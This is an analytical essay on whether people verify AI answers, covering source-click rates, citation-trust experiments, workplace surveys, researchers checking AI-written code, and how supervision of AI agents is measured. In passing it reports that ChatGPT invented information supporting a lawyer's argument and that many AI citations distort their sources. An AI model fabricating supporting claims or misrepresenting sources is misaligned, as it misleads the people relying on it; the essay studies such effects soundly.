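The share of people who ever open a source can be much higher than the share of answers for which people open one. Suppose 1,000 people each get 100 chatbot answers in a month. Of these people, 750 never open a source, and the other 250 each open one for 4 answers. Together they open a source for 1,000 of the 100,000 answers, or 1%. If a survey asks whether they ever click on sources, 25% will truthfully say yes, even though each of them accepts 96 out of 100 answers without opening a source.

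The same figures can arise even if everyone is equally likely to click. If everyone had a 1% chance of opening a source for each answer, about 25% of people would have opened at least one after 29 answers, and 63% after 100. The share of people who "click sometimes" therefore depends on how long a period they have in mind. People's habits do also differ a great deal. In the model by Chapekis and colleagues, someone whose tendency to click was one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking a search result.

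Counting people instead of answers may not explain the whole gap. The Ipsos figure concerns links in "a response". If respondents took that to mean a typical response, and 26% of them would click as they said, about a quarter of responses should lead to a click. The recorded share of ChatGPT messages that lead to a click is about a twentieth of that.

Respondents may have imagined a question that mattered to them, although most of what they ask a chatbot matters little. They may also have recalled an hour spent reading about a diagnosis more easily than the many answers they accepted that week without checking. Some may have wanted to appear careful. To measure these errors, researchers would have to log people's clicks for a few weeks and then ask the same people how often they had clicked.

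People seem to predict their own clicking poorly. The Ipsos respondents thought they would click a little more in AI Mode than on a search page with an Overview, but Agarwal and Sen recorded less clicking in AI Mode than on ordinary Google. Reeves reports that an Overview reduced people's propensity to click by 18%, about half the reduction in the experiment.

Surveys about checking in general are even harder to compare with click logs. Two thirds of Pyae's respondents said they double-check, but they were asked about information they act on, and there are many answers that people never act on. These respondents could all be telling the truth even if they opened the sources of only 1% of their answers.

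### Reasons to leave a link unopened

Many questions are too trivial for their answers to be worth checking. A person who asks how to spell "accommodate" can usually see that the answer looks right, and little will happen if it's wrong. Someone who asks over dinner how old an actor is may soon forget the answer, and has accepted it only in the sense of not objecting to it.

Users may also leave a source unopened because the preview is enough for them. A user who sees a health service named among the sources beside Google's summary may feel no need to read its page. She is then relying partly on the health service's reputation and partly on the assumption that Google has summarised the page correctly.

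Other users check an answer by searching again or going directly to another site or chatbot. Pew's categories would include the second search under "continuing to search Google" and the direct visit under "leaving Google to browse a different site". People took one of these two steps after about two thirds of searches, with or without a summary. Most of them were probably not checking anything, but the records don't show who was checking and who had moved on to another subject. Shi and colleagues similarly warn that when no visit is recorded, the answer may have been satisfactory, the user may have given up on the task, or the data may not have shown where a visit came from.

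People may also leave a link unopened because they distrust the source. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that the Ipsos respondents were most willing to stop at the answer if they completely distrusted the cited sources (35%) or completely trusted them (32%). A reader who thinks a site is worthless has little to learn from opening it. She may also reject the answer, but a log of clicks would not distinguish her from a reader who believed it.

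Even when an answer has links, not opening them is evidence of trust only if the person used the answer and a mistake in it could have done some harm. Shi and colleagues could not see what people had asked ChatGPT, so they could not distinguish someone who took two medicines because of its answer from someone who asked out of curiosity.

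## Does opening a source show distrust?

Clicks on sources could measure distrust if people open a source because they doubt the answer, but the evidence conflicts. In experiments, people gave lower ratings to the chatbot answers they checked. In a large survey, however, people who trust AI answers reported opening sources more often than people who distrust AI answers did. Both results could be right, because someone who trusts AI search more than most people do may still open sources mainly when an answer looks wrong.

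### Hovering over a citation

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested the theory of trust as anti-monitoring. This is the experiment with random citations that later appeared as *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. In March 2024, 303 people recruited online each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own. It answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

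Participants saw zero, one or five citations with every answer, shown as small numbers, depending on their group. For the "valid" citations, the researchers entered ChatGPT's answer into Google and cited the top results, rather than pages ChatGPT had used. Other participants got random citations, which led to pages found for someone else's questions.

A check meant moving the mouse over one of the numbers, which displayed a web address, so a participant could check an answer without reading any of the source. Counting hovers can also give much higher rates than counting clicks. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which the hover rate for ChatGPT's references was about 22% and the click rate about 12%.

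Ding and colleagues' participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. After adjustment for age, politics and other characteristics, each extra point of trust went with 0.058 fewer checks per answer. The researchers describe the outcome as 0 or 1 for each answer, but their results fit a count of hovers better, with an average of roughly 0.3 per answer. If so, people hovered about 0.23 more times for an answer they rated 4 than for one they rated 8, a substantial difference.

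The result is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, when 303 people gave about ten each.

The number of citations affected checking much more than it affected trust. Among people who saw one citation per answer, 25% checked at least once, compared with 58% of those who saw five. The two groups' average trust ratings were almost the same, at 8.10 and 8.17. A researcher with only the hover records might have concluded that extra citations made people suspicious.

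### Did the doubt come before the check?

Participants rated their trust in each answer once, after any hovering over citations. Suppose a woman asks when a bridge in her home town opened. She may doubt the year she gets, hover over the citation to check it, and rate the answer 5. Or she may believe the year, hover out of curiosity, see that the citation links to a garden-furniture shop, and rate the answer 5 for that reason. Ding and colleagues' data would look the same in both cases.

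Comparing checked answers that had relevant citations with checked answers that had random ones would help show whether doubt leads people to check or checking creates the doubt. If doubt comes first, both kinds of answer should get low ratings. If checking creates the doubt, ratings should be lower mainly for answers with random citations, since a relevant citation gives no new cause for concern. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, not significantly below the 7.73 for answers without citations. Ding and colleagues give no average for checked answers with relevant citations.

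Answers with random citations got lower ratings overall, by 0.27 of a point. People noticing the irrelevant addresses can't be the main reason, because random and relevant citations looked the same until someone hovered over them. Since people checked only about a tenth of the answers, each checked answer would have had to lose almost three points to lower the average that much, and an average of 7.55 is far too high for that. The two kinds of citation went to different people, so one group may simply have given higher ratings.

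People with random citations also hovered about half as often per answer. Perhaps some of them saw an irrelevant address and decided that hovering was a waste of time. If so, people can check less because they have lost confidence in the check, even if they trust the answers no more than before.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that recorded actual clicks on sources. In it, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI system called Theta. Each person received four answers with sources, for a total of 1,232, and people clicked on at least one source for 318 of these. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated Theta's justification 4.58 on average when they had clicked and 5.08 when they had not. The researchers note that a poor justification may have led people to click, or that the sources may have lowered their opinion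 of the justification.

Much of the gap may reflect differences between people. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time. These two groups gave 76% of the 1,232 answers, and because no one in them varied, their data can't show whether the same person clicks more when in doubt.

Another comparison suggests that the sources did create some doubt. People who clicked rated Theta's justification lower than people who didn't, by 0.25 points when Theta was right and 0.79 points when it was wrong. If the people who clicked were just harsher judges, the two gaps should be about equal. People also opened sources about as often for right answers as for wrong ones, so they don't seem to have sensed in advance which answers were wrong. More likely, some of them opened a source and found that it contradicted Theta.

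*PaperTrail* (2026) supports the same explanation. It describes a tool that matches the claims in a chatbot's answer with claims and evidence in scientific papers. In a study, 26 researchers used both this tool and ordinary citations, and they trusted the chatbot's answers less when they had the tool. The tool showed them the evidence whether or not they were already suspicious, so earlier doubts can't explain the difference. But participants were short of time and didn't engage much with the evidence, so the look of the display alone may have made them wary.

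Outside the laboratory, people who open a source often have reason to trust the AI less. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten AI models and found that 30.6% distorted what the source said.

### Why would people who trust AI click more?

For its *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, the Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. It asked those who had seen an AI answer in their search results in the past week how often they click through to the sources. Of the 3,356 who trusted such answers, 46% said "always" or "often", compared with 20% of the 1,388 who distrusted them.

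The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click on a source to learn more, not to test the answer. It also suggests that people who click may come to trust AI answers because they see that the sources support those answers. Checking would then increase trust, the reverse of what happened with *PaperTrail*. Both effects are possible, depending on what people find.

The survey's figures for each age group imply that age accounts for less than one percentage point of the gap, even though younger people were slightly more trusting and said they click more.

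The published figures also imply that people who neither trusted nor distrusted AI answers clicked about as rarely as those who distrusted them, with around 20% saying "always" or "often". If distrust put people off clicking, the neutral group should have clicked more than those who distrusted the answers. The people who trust AI answers stand out, perhaps because they are more interested in what they search for or more inclined to give positive answers in surveys.

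The survey also relies on people's own reports of how often they click, which are far higher than recorded rates. If people who trust AI exaggerate more than others, perhaps to show that their trust isn't naive, part of the reported gap is due to that exaggeration.

### What did Li and Aral count?

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) seems to offer behavioural evidence for the same pattern. Its 4,927 participants matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read answers to the same nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six versions. One presented the text as an ordinary search result, and the other five presented it as AI-generated, either plain or with an added feature such as source links or coloured highlighting of uncertain statements.

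Participants rated how far they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral measured trust as the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. They conclude that people who trust AI search more click more on its results and spend less time evaluating them.

Li and Aral's supplementary material shows that they counted every click on the page, not just clicks on sources. The page also contained the five trust questions and one about sharing the answer. Answering these takes at least six clicks, and people made about eight and a half clicks per page. Only 785 people, fewer than one in five of those in this analysis, had source links to open.

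The differences were also tiny. Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.107 more clicks per page, or about one more click over all nine pages, and with 1.1 seconds less on a page that took around 50 seconds. Trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in either measure.

People who saw source links made 0.33 more clicks per page than people who saw the plain AI answer. The difference between highlighting and the plain answer was larger, with 0.41 fewer clicks for people who saw highlighting, even though neither of these two versions had sources to click on. The count must therefore include other behaviour, such as changing ratings. The shorter times fit the idea that people who trust an answer examine it less, but people who tick high ratings quickly would produce the same result.

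Li and Aral's finding is therefore poor evidence that trust leads people to open sources. The remaining conflict is mainly between the Reuters Institute survey and the experiments in which people rated individual answers.

### One person's doubts, another person's habits

Users of AI search, like the dairy operators who watched the flow gauge, may differ for reasons unrelated to trust in how often they check. Suppose Asha and Tomas each get 100 answers from an AI search engine. Asha follows the news closely, enjoys using the search engine and doubts 20 of its answers. Tomas has little interest in it and doubts 50.

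| Sources opened | Asha | Tomas | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| For answers they believe | 20 of 80 (25%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 22 of 130 (17%) |
| For answers they doubt | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 18 of 70 (26%) |
| For all answers | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

A survey would show that Asha, who trusts the search engine more than Tomas does, opens three times as many sources. An experiment that recorded their trust in each answer would show that both open more sources for answers they doubt. Both results are correct, but only the experiment shows how opening a source relates to trust in a particular answer.

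Some evidence suggests that people vary their checking in this way. One respondent quoted in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* verifies answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear". Another is more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when it seems illogical, or when they know too little to judge it. The last reason needn't involve distrust, since a person may check an answer about tax law because she has no opinion about whether it is right.

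In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) observed a similar change in behaviour. They asked 21 people with technical expertise to think aloud while using Google and one of three answer engines (search tools that write answers with citations). In one part of the session, participants gave their opinions on public debates, then ran searches that either supported or opposed their own view. For example, someone who approves of zoos might search for reasons why zoos should or should not exist.

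On average, participants hovered over 1.08 citations and clicked on 0.48 in searches that supported their view, compared with 2.95 and 1.72 in searches that opposed it. Since the same people ran both kinds of search, their general habits can't easily explain the difference. They may have doubted answers they disagreed with, or the unfamiliar arguments may have interested them more. The researchers had encouraged them to explore the results in depth, so they probably clicked more than they would have at home.

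### Distrustful users who ignore the answer

A person who distrusts AI answers may skip them entirely and so never check one. When Google puts a summary above its results, she can scroll past it and open an ordinary link. In a survey, she would truthfully say that she rarely clicks on the summary's sources.

A difference in what was measured might reconcile the Reuters Institute survey with Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment, in which people who had reported high trust clicked somewhat less than others when they saw summaries. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to any outside site, whereas the Reuters Institute asked about the sources that AI answers link to. People who ignore the summary and use the ordinary results would have a high click rate in the experiment and a low one in the survey.

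Others avoid the tool altogether. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about three quarters of Americans who don't use chatbots said not trusting the chatbots' accuracy was a major (45%) or minor (30%) reason. One participant in Venkit and colleagues' study found it tedious to compare an answer with its source and said they "would have just gone to the website in the first place".

A study of chatbot users leaves out many of the most distrustful people. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of people who don't. The users who distrust chatbots most may keep using them for some other reason, such as speed, and their clicking habits may differ from those of people who stopped using chatbots.

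### Clicking to read on

In the same Reuters Institute survey, people in 27 countries and territories gave their reasons for clicking through to original news stories. Among those who click through from chatbots, 51% said they want more detail, compared with 59% for search engines and 60% for social media. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to say they want to verify the news or find out about the source. The gap between the share who want detail and the share who want to verify was also smaller among chatbot users.

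Even with chatbots, opening a source does not reliably show doubt. Someone who reads a two-sentence summary of an election result may believe every word and open the article to learn how her own district voted. She may also be both curious and doubtful, or find a mistake while reading for pleasure.

Users' messages may reveal more about their motives than their clicks do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots, distinguishes checking from challenging. A user who replies "Where does it say that?" is checking the answer, and one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging it. A challenge is better evidence of disbelief, although the user may be mistaken. A user may ask for evidence out of doubt, but a student may also ask because they need a reference for an essay.

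### Citations reassure people who never open them

Citations let people check an answer, but they also make it look more trustworthy, so someone who sees a citation may feel no need to open it.

In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw source links trusted the answers 0.09 of a point more on a seven-point scale than people who saw the same answers without links. Replacing one of the links in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference to trust. Because participants spent the most time on their first page, the researchers also looked separately at people whose first answer contained a bad link, and they did not trust that answer significantly less either.

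Ding and colleagues also found that relevant citations increased trust, by 0.39 points on the ten-point scale. They report that even random citations raised trust, but the rise calculated from their figures is only about 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance.

One participant in Venkit and colleagues' study described the effect: "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it." All 21 participants complained of citations that didn't match the text. They could notice the mismatches partly because they were asking about their own fields and examining the results closely. A casual user may see only that the answer has citations. In the study that recorded hovers and clicks on references, people were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

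The experiment with Theta shows both effects. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, but reduced the share who agreed with the wrong answer from 78% to 68%. Across all of Theta's wrong answers, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% for people who had no sources. So the unopened sources made people more certain, but there is no sign that they made people accept more wrong answers. This may not hold for ordinary chatbots, because the sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate.

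It is hard to compare systems by their click rates because citations can affect both trust and checking. If a company adds citations to a chatbot that had none, trust may rise, and so may checking, because people now have something to click on. Among people who see the same citations, those who open one may still be the ones who doubt the answer.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out whether doubt leads to checking or follows from it, researchers would have to measure people's trust before they can see any source, and control whether they see one. Each participant could read 60 answers and rate her trust in each before any citations appear. Then 20 answers chosen at random would come with no source, another 20 would have a source that opens automatically, and the remaining 20 would have a source she could choose to open. Half of the sources would support the answer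 and half would contradict it. She would then rate her trust in each answer again.

For some answers, also chosen at random, the researchers would first tell her truthfully that the system is often wrong about that kind of question. She could discard any answer or search elsewhere. Whenever she opened a source, they would ask whether she was doing so to check the answer or to read more.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
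|---|---|
| Doubt leads people to check | A participant opens more sources for answers she first rated low, and after a warning |
| Checking creates doubt | Ratings fall when a contradicting source opens automatically, compared with answers that get no source |
| Curiosity leads people to click | A participant opens more sources on subjects that interest her, even for answers she rated highly |
| Distrustful people ignore the answer | People with low trust in the system discard its answers or search elsewhere instead of opening sources |

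More than one of these explanations may be true, and the experiment could show how much each contributes. Asking people to rate their trust may itself prompt them to check, so one group should skip the first rating.

The researchers could also compare each person's answer to the Reuters Institute's question with logs of that person's ordinary searches. If people who trust AI answers say they click more but the logs show no difference, inaccurate self-reports would largely explain why the survey contradicts the experiments.

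## Who checks generative AI output at work, and does confidence predict it?

People who use AI at work have more reason to check its answers than people looking up trivia, because a mistake could end up in a legal document or a leaflet for patients. Most evidence on whether they check comes from surveys. Workers who are confident that the AI can do a task report scrutinizing its output less, while those who are confident in their own ability report scrutinizing it more.

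### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT. Each person described three real tasks, which yielded 936 usable examples.

For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate its output. Separate questionnaires measured their general trust in generative AI and how much they tend to reflect on their work.

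Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples (59%). The table shows how the odds changed with each kind of confidence when the other ratings stayed the same. The last column shows the effect of that change on an example that started with a 60% chance of critical thinking.

| One point more of | Change in the odds of critical thinking | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the AI can do the task | −50% | 43% |
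| Confidence in doing the task without AI | +30% | 66% |
| Confidence in evaluating the output | +36% | 67% |

General trust in AI had almost no association with critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.01, compared with −0.69 for confidence in the AI on the task). General trust may still matter, because the model also included confidence in the AI for each task, and someone who trusts AI in general is probably more confident in it for many tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that these confidence ratings may already have captured what general trust would have explained.

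The survey collected three examples from each person, so it could in principle show whether people scrutinise AI less on the tasks where they are most confident in it. The analysis accounted for some people reporting more critical thinking than others overall. But it used the raw confidence ratings, so its result mixes differences between tasks done by the same person with differences between people.

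### Critical thinking includes more than checking

The 59% is not a checking rate. Participants used the term "critical thinking" for many things, including setting a goal, rewording a prompt and making an email sound more like themselves, and some of these are not checks. Before answering, they had also read examples of critical thinking, such as verifying that code was accurate, which may have reminded them of checks or led them to count very small ones.

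In their written answers, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing AI output with an outside source or their own knowledge. One nurse, for example, compared a ChatGPT leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 participants described checking the sources that the AI had cited. If other workers behave similarly, a log of clicks on a chatbot's links would miss most of their cross-checking.

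The most common reason participants gave for not thinking critically was trust in the AI or reliance on it, which 83 people mentioned. Another 58 found the output hard to inspect, often because they didn't know the subject. The task seemed trivial to 55 people, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative wrote, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job". Someone who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT left the verification to another part of the team, so the organisation may still have checked the output thoroughly even though that person did not.

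### From producing work to checking it

Generative AI can make checking a larger part of someone's job even if they spend little more time on it. Suppose an analyst used to spend three hours writing a report and 30 minutes checking it. With AI, she produces a draft in 10 minutes and spends 40 minutes checking it. Checking has risen from 14% to 80% of her time on the report, although it takes only 10 minutes longer.

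Lee and colleagues describe this as a shift from carrying out tasks to overseeing them. Workers gather less information and solve fewer problems themselves, but spend more effort verifying what the AI has gathered and fitting its answers into their own work. One lawyer used ChatGPT to find relevant laws but had to verify them by hand because it tended to invent information that supported his argument. A programmer found that adapting the AI's code to his existing code took more effort than writing it himself would have.

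The ratings of effort partly support this description. For each task, participants compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI. They reported that evaluating the work took more effort with AI in 16% of the examples where they rated it, compared with 4% to 5% for each of the other five, such as recalling facts or putting ideas together. But they reported that evaluation took less effort in 55% of examples, so for most tasks people did not feel that AI had made checking harder.

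When people report less effort, the AI may have helped them check or done part of the checking, or they may have checked less. Some participants also confused the effort of thinking critically with the effort of the whole task, especially when they were satisfied with the answer. The analyst above might remember that the report was much easier with AI and answer "less effort" to every question, even though she spent longer checking it.

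To report effort, participants also had to remember what they did with AI and estimate how hard the same task would have been without it. They chose their own examples, so they may have picked tasks that were easy to remember or that showed them at their best. The survey did not measure whether their checks caught any errors.

### What does the 66% figure mean?

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, report a much larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, with more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They write that two thirds of employees who use AI say they have relied on its output at work "without critically evaluating the information it provides (66%)". This result has become a common statistic about failure to check.

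The survey asked respondents how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information", and 34% said never, 24% said rarely, and 42% said sometimes, often or very often. The 66% who did not answer "never" would include an employee who evaluated 99 outputs out of 100 and skipped only a low-stakes one, such as a birthday message.

Others have reported this as what employees generally do. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports that 66% of employees "trust LLM outputs without checking them". The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* says that many people "rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy (66%)". Both versions leave out how often people do this. The first also gives trust as the reason, which the survey item did not cover, and narrows the result to language models, although the survey covered all kinds of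 AI tools.

The same employees also said how often they do five things that Gillespie and colleagues call critical engagement, such as verifying the accuracy of AI output before using it. On average, about half said they do these things most of the time or always, and no more than 7% answered "never" for any of them. So nearly everyone evaluates AI output sometimes, though most have failed to at some point.

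### Trust can matter without showing up in a simple correlation

Gillespie and colleagues modelled critical engagement with AI among employees whose organisations use it. Other things being equal, employees with more trust in AI at work engaged with it less critically (B = −.24). Those who knew more about AI and felt more able to use it engaged more critically (B = .41), as did those who had seen it improve performance at work (B = .21).

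Employees who trust AI also tend to know more about it and to report more benefits, which could hide the effect of trust. The report gives correlations of .23 to .45 between trust and various measures of AI literacy, and .53 between trust and positive impacts. If the coefficients are standardised and the correlation between trust and literacy is .4, the simple correlation between trust and critical engagement would be roughly

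−.24 + (.41 × .4) + (.21 × .53) = .04

This estimate ignores two weaker predictors, but it shows how trust could reduce checking among people with similar knowledge and experience even when a survey that measures only trust and checking finds no relationship between them, as Pyae's chatbot survey did.

Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%), but also more likely to say that they regularly engage critically with AI (53% compared with 40%). These results don't necessarily conflict, because trained employees may know which checks are worthwhile and skip the rest, or may just be more willing to admit to skipping one. The complacency score also includes acts that have little to do with checking, such as uploading company information to a public chatbot.

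### How researchers check AI-written code

Surveys that ask whether people "evaluate" or "verify" AI output don't show how they check it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, asked researchers who write code, most of them at American universities, to describe one recent task and how they decided the AI's output was acceptable. They collected 527 accounts in the summer of 2025, and 506 had enough detail to classify.

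| How researchers said they judged the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph it produced | 16.2% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known or earlier one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |

These figures are minimums, because someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have looked carefully at the results. Likewise, the share of researchers who ever use automated tests may be higher than 2.8%.

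How much a check reveals depends on the task. If someone asks AI to make the bars of a chart blue, they can see whether it worked by looking at the chart. If they ask it to merge two tables of patient records, the code may run without an error message but drop a tenth of the patients. One respondent checked for this kind of error by first running the code on two small files for which the right answer was obvious.

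O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that bring in independent evidence from checks that stay within the person's exchange with the AI. A hand calculation or an earlier program gives the researcher a separate standard for the right answer. Running the code and asking the same AI to explain it are useful, but they don't provide that standard.

The respondents also gave the three confidence ratings from Lee and colleagues' survey. Those with less than about four years of programming experience tended to be more confident in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience tended to be more confident in themselves. But the number of kinds of check they reported did not vary with experience (r = −.03).

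Their confidence in their own evaluation was also almost unrelated to how many kinds of check they reported (r = .05). It correlated more strongly with their confidence that the AI could do the task (r = .33) and that they could do it alone (r = .30). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that trust in the tool may partly replace verification, but note that short written accounts may be too crude to show a real link. At the least, a researcher's stated confidence that the code is right does not show that she checked it thoroughly.

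### Whether people check and how many sources they use

*Alignment Debt*, the survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, separately measured whether people check AI output against any outside source and how many kinds of source they use. Questions about double-checking often combine the two. Of those surveyed, 84.6% said they check output this way, at work or elsewhere. Most people who reported one to three types of difficulty with AI named just one kind of source, and Google was by far the most popular.

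People who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to say they check AI output (91.5%, compared with 80.8% of the others). Complaints about the AI's grasp of their language or culture were not significantly associated with checking. This pattern fits the idea that people check answers because they doubt their accuracy, although checking also uncovers errors to complain about. Neither of the survey's two measures of checking shows how often people do it.

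In *Usable Is Not Enough*, 63 people used the paper's literature-review system for about 15 minutes, then rated their trust in its work "without additional human checking". The average rating was 3.02 out of 5, the lowest for any positively worded statement about the system, though 35% of people chose 4 or 5 and 30% chose 1 or 2. People who expected the system to save more time trusted its unchecked work somewhat more (rank correlation .30).

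The word "additional" makes these answers hard to interpret. The system already stops at three points for the user to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. Someone who gave a 5 may have meant that these three checks were enough. However, a user can pass each check with a single confirmation, so the system would record three completed checks even if the user had read nothing.

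### Supervising AI agents

Counting approvals is an even bigger problem with AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. The user can be asked to approve each step, or can let the agent work and intervene when something looks wrong. In the terms used for the dairy controller, approving a step is a form of verification, and watching the agent work is monitoring.

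Two hypothetical programmers each use an agent that takes 50 actions in an afternoon. The first is new to agents and approves all 50 actions one at a time, but reads only the first few closely. The second has used agents for a year. She lets her agent act without prior approval, follows a running list of its changes and stops it three times.

| What a researcher counts | New user | Experienced user |
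|---|---|---|
| Actions approved individually | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Interruptions | 0 | 3 |

The new user checks everything and the experienced user checks nothing if checking is measured by approvals, but only the experienced user checks if it is measured by interruptions. If people move from approving to interrupting as they gain experience, a falling approval rate may reflect a change in how they supervise the agent rather than less supervision. The experienced user probably does trust the agent more in one respect, since she lets it act before she has seen what it will do.

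Interruptions are also an unreliable measure of how often a user checks an agent's work. If she watches for an hour and sees nothing wrong, she leaves no record, and she will interrupt a better agent less often even if she watches it just as closely. She may also interrupt because she has changed her mind about what she wants. A fairer measure would combine interruptions with a log of which changes she opened and for how long, and a record of which of a few harmless planted errors she caught.

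Agents can also run their own tests, which changes what the user needs to check. Most of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues surveyed were not yet using agents, but the team expects that scientists who do use them may spend less time devising checks and more time judging whether the agent's checks are suitable. These judgments may leave no trace in the code or the chat, so the team recommends observing scientists while they work.

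### Does confidence reduce checking, or do easy tasks explain both?

One of Lee and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional and never considered thinking critically about it, because "I knew ChatGPT could do it without difficulty". This confidence may have stopped the participant from checking, or the task may have been so simple that even a doubtful user wouldn't have bothered.

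Easy tasks could produce the whole association between confidence and checking, as an invented example shows. Workers use AI for 100 routine tasks and 100 demanding ones. They check 30% of the routine tasks and 80% of the demanding ones, regardless of how confident they are in the AI. But they are confident in it for 80 of the routine tasks and only 20 of the demanding ones.

| Tasks checked | Routine | Demanding | All |
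|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in the AI | 24 of 80 (30%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Not confident in the AI | 6 of 20 (30%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Overall, workers check much less when they are confident, even though confidence has no effect on checking within either kind of task. Lee and colleagues accounted for whether a task involved creating something, finding information or getting advice, and this made no significant difference. But they did not measure how difficult each task was or how much a mistake would have mattered, and they say their analysis does not establish causation.

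However, ease alone doesn't explain these results well. Easy tasks should also make workers more confident in themselves, but self-confidence was associated with more critical thinking. The explanation works better for tasks that are easy for the AI but not for the worker, such as correcting grammar in a second language. It also works for low-stakes tasks, which people may readily give to AI and check little.

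Skill may explain the result for self-confidence. A lawyer who could have found the relevant laws herself can recognise a wrong answer and knows where to look up the right one. Her skill would lead her to check more than a beginner, even if her confidence had no effect.

Participants rated the AI after finishing the task, so checking may also have changed their confidence, as it may have in the citation experiments. All the examples came from tasks for which people had chosen to use AI. A worker who thinks AI is hopeless at tax questions has no tax example to describe, so the survey can't show how she would treat its answers.

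*Panel data*, which follow the same people over time, would remove some of these problems. For several months, a company could ask employees to rate their confidence in the AI just before they see its answer, and to say how difficult the task is and how serious a mistake would be. Software would record which sources they opened and which tests they ran. Researchers could then see whether the same accountant checks less when she is more confident in the AI than usual on a similar task. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers of AI tools collect such data through usage logs and short questions during the working day.

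An employee's confidence in AI might rise because a new version really had improved. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving all employees the same tasks and the same AI answers, some with planted errors, and telling a randomly chosen half how often the AI had succeeded at such tasks before. If employees told of a good record became more confident and checked less, easy tasks couldn't be the reason, because both groups would have the same tasks. If they became more confident but checked just as much, the association between confidence and checking in the surveys would probably have more to do with the kinds of task people give to AI. The planted errors would show whether employees who checked less also missed more mistakes.

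## How much of the failure to check comes from the cost of checking?

A person may skip a check because it would take more time, effort or money than it is likely to save. The sales representative who told Lee and colleagues about a daily quota had a reason of this kind, unrelated to trust in AI. In several experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easier. Other experiments found no such effect, and none of these experiments measured what share of skipped checks resulted from the time, effort or money that checking takes.

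### When is a check worth its cost?

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities: a person's estimate r of the chance that an output is right, the chance d that a check would catch an error, the loss L she avoids if she catches one, and the cost c of the check.

If she accepts the output without checking, her expected loss is (1 − r)L. If she checks, she pays c and still loses L whenever the output is wrong and the check misses the error, so her expected cost is c + (1 − r)(1 − d)L. Checking is therefore the better choice when

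(1 − r)·d·L > c

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot whether she must charge sales tax on an order. She thinks the answer is 98% likely to be right, a mistake would cost her $100, and a check would catch 90% of mistakes. The check is therefore worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $100, or $1.80. If finding the rule on a government website would take $1 worth of her time, she should check. Another owner has the same beliefs, but his government's website is badly organised and searching it would take $5 worth of his time, so he should accept the answer without checking. Although the two owners trust the chatbot equally, she would check every answer like this and he would check none.

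L is the loss avoided, which may be less than the harm a mistake does. If the first owner finds a mistake and then has to pay $30 for a correct answer, she saves only $70, and the check is worth $1.26.

The rule treats each output separately, so it leaves out what users learn about the system from a check. A new user who expects to ask 500 similar questions may sensibly spend $5 checking an early answer, because the result helps her decide how closely to check the rest. New users may therefore check often because they want to learn about the system, even if they have no particular doubts about it.

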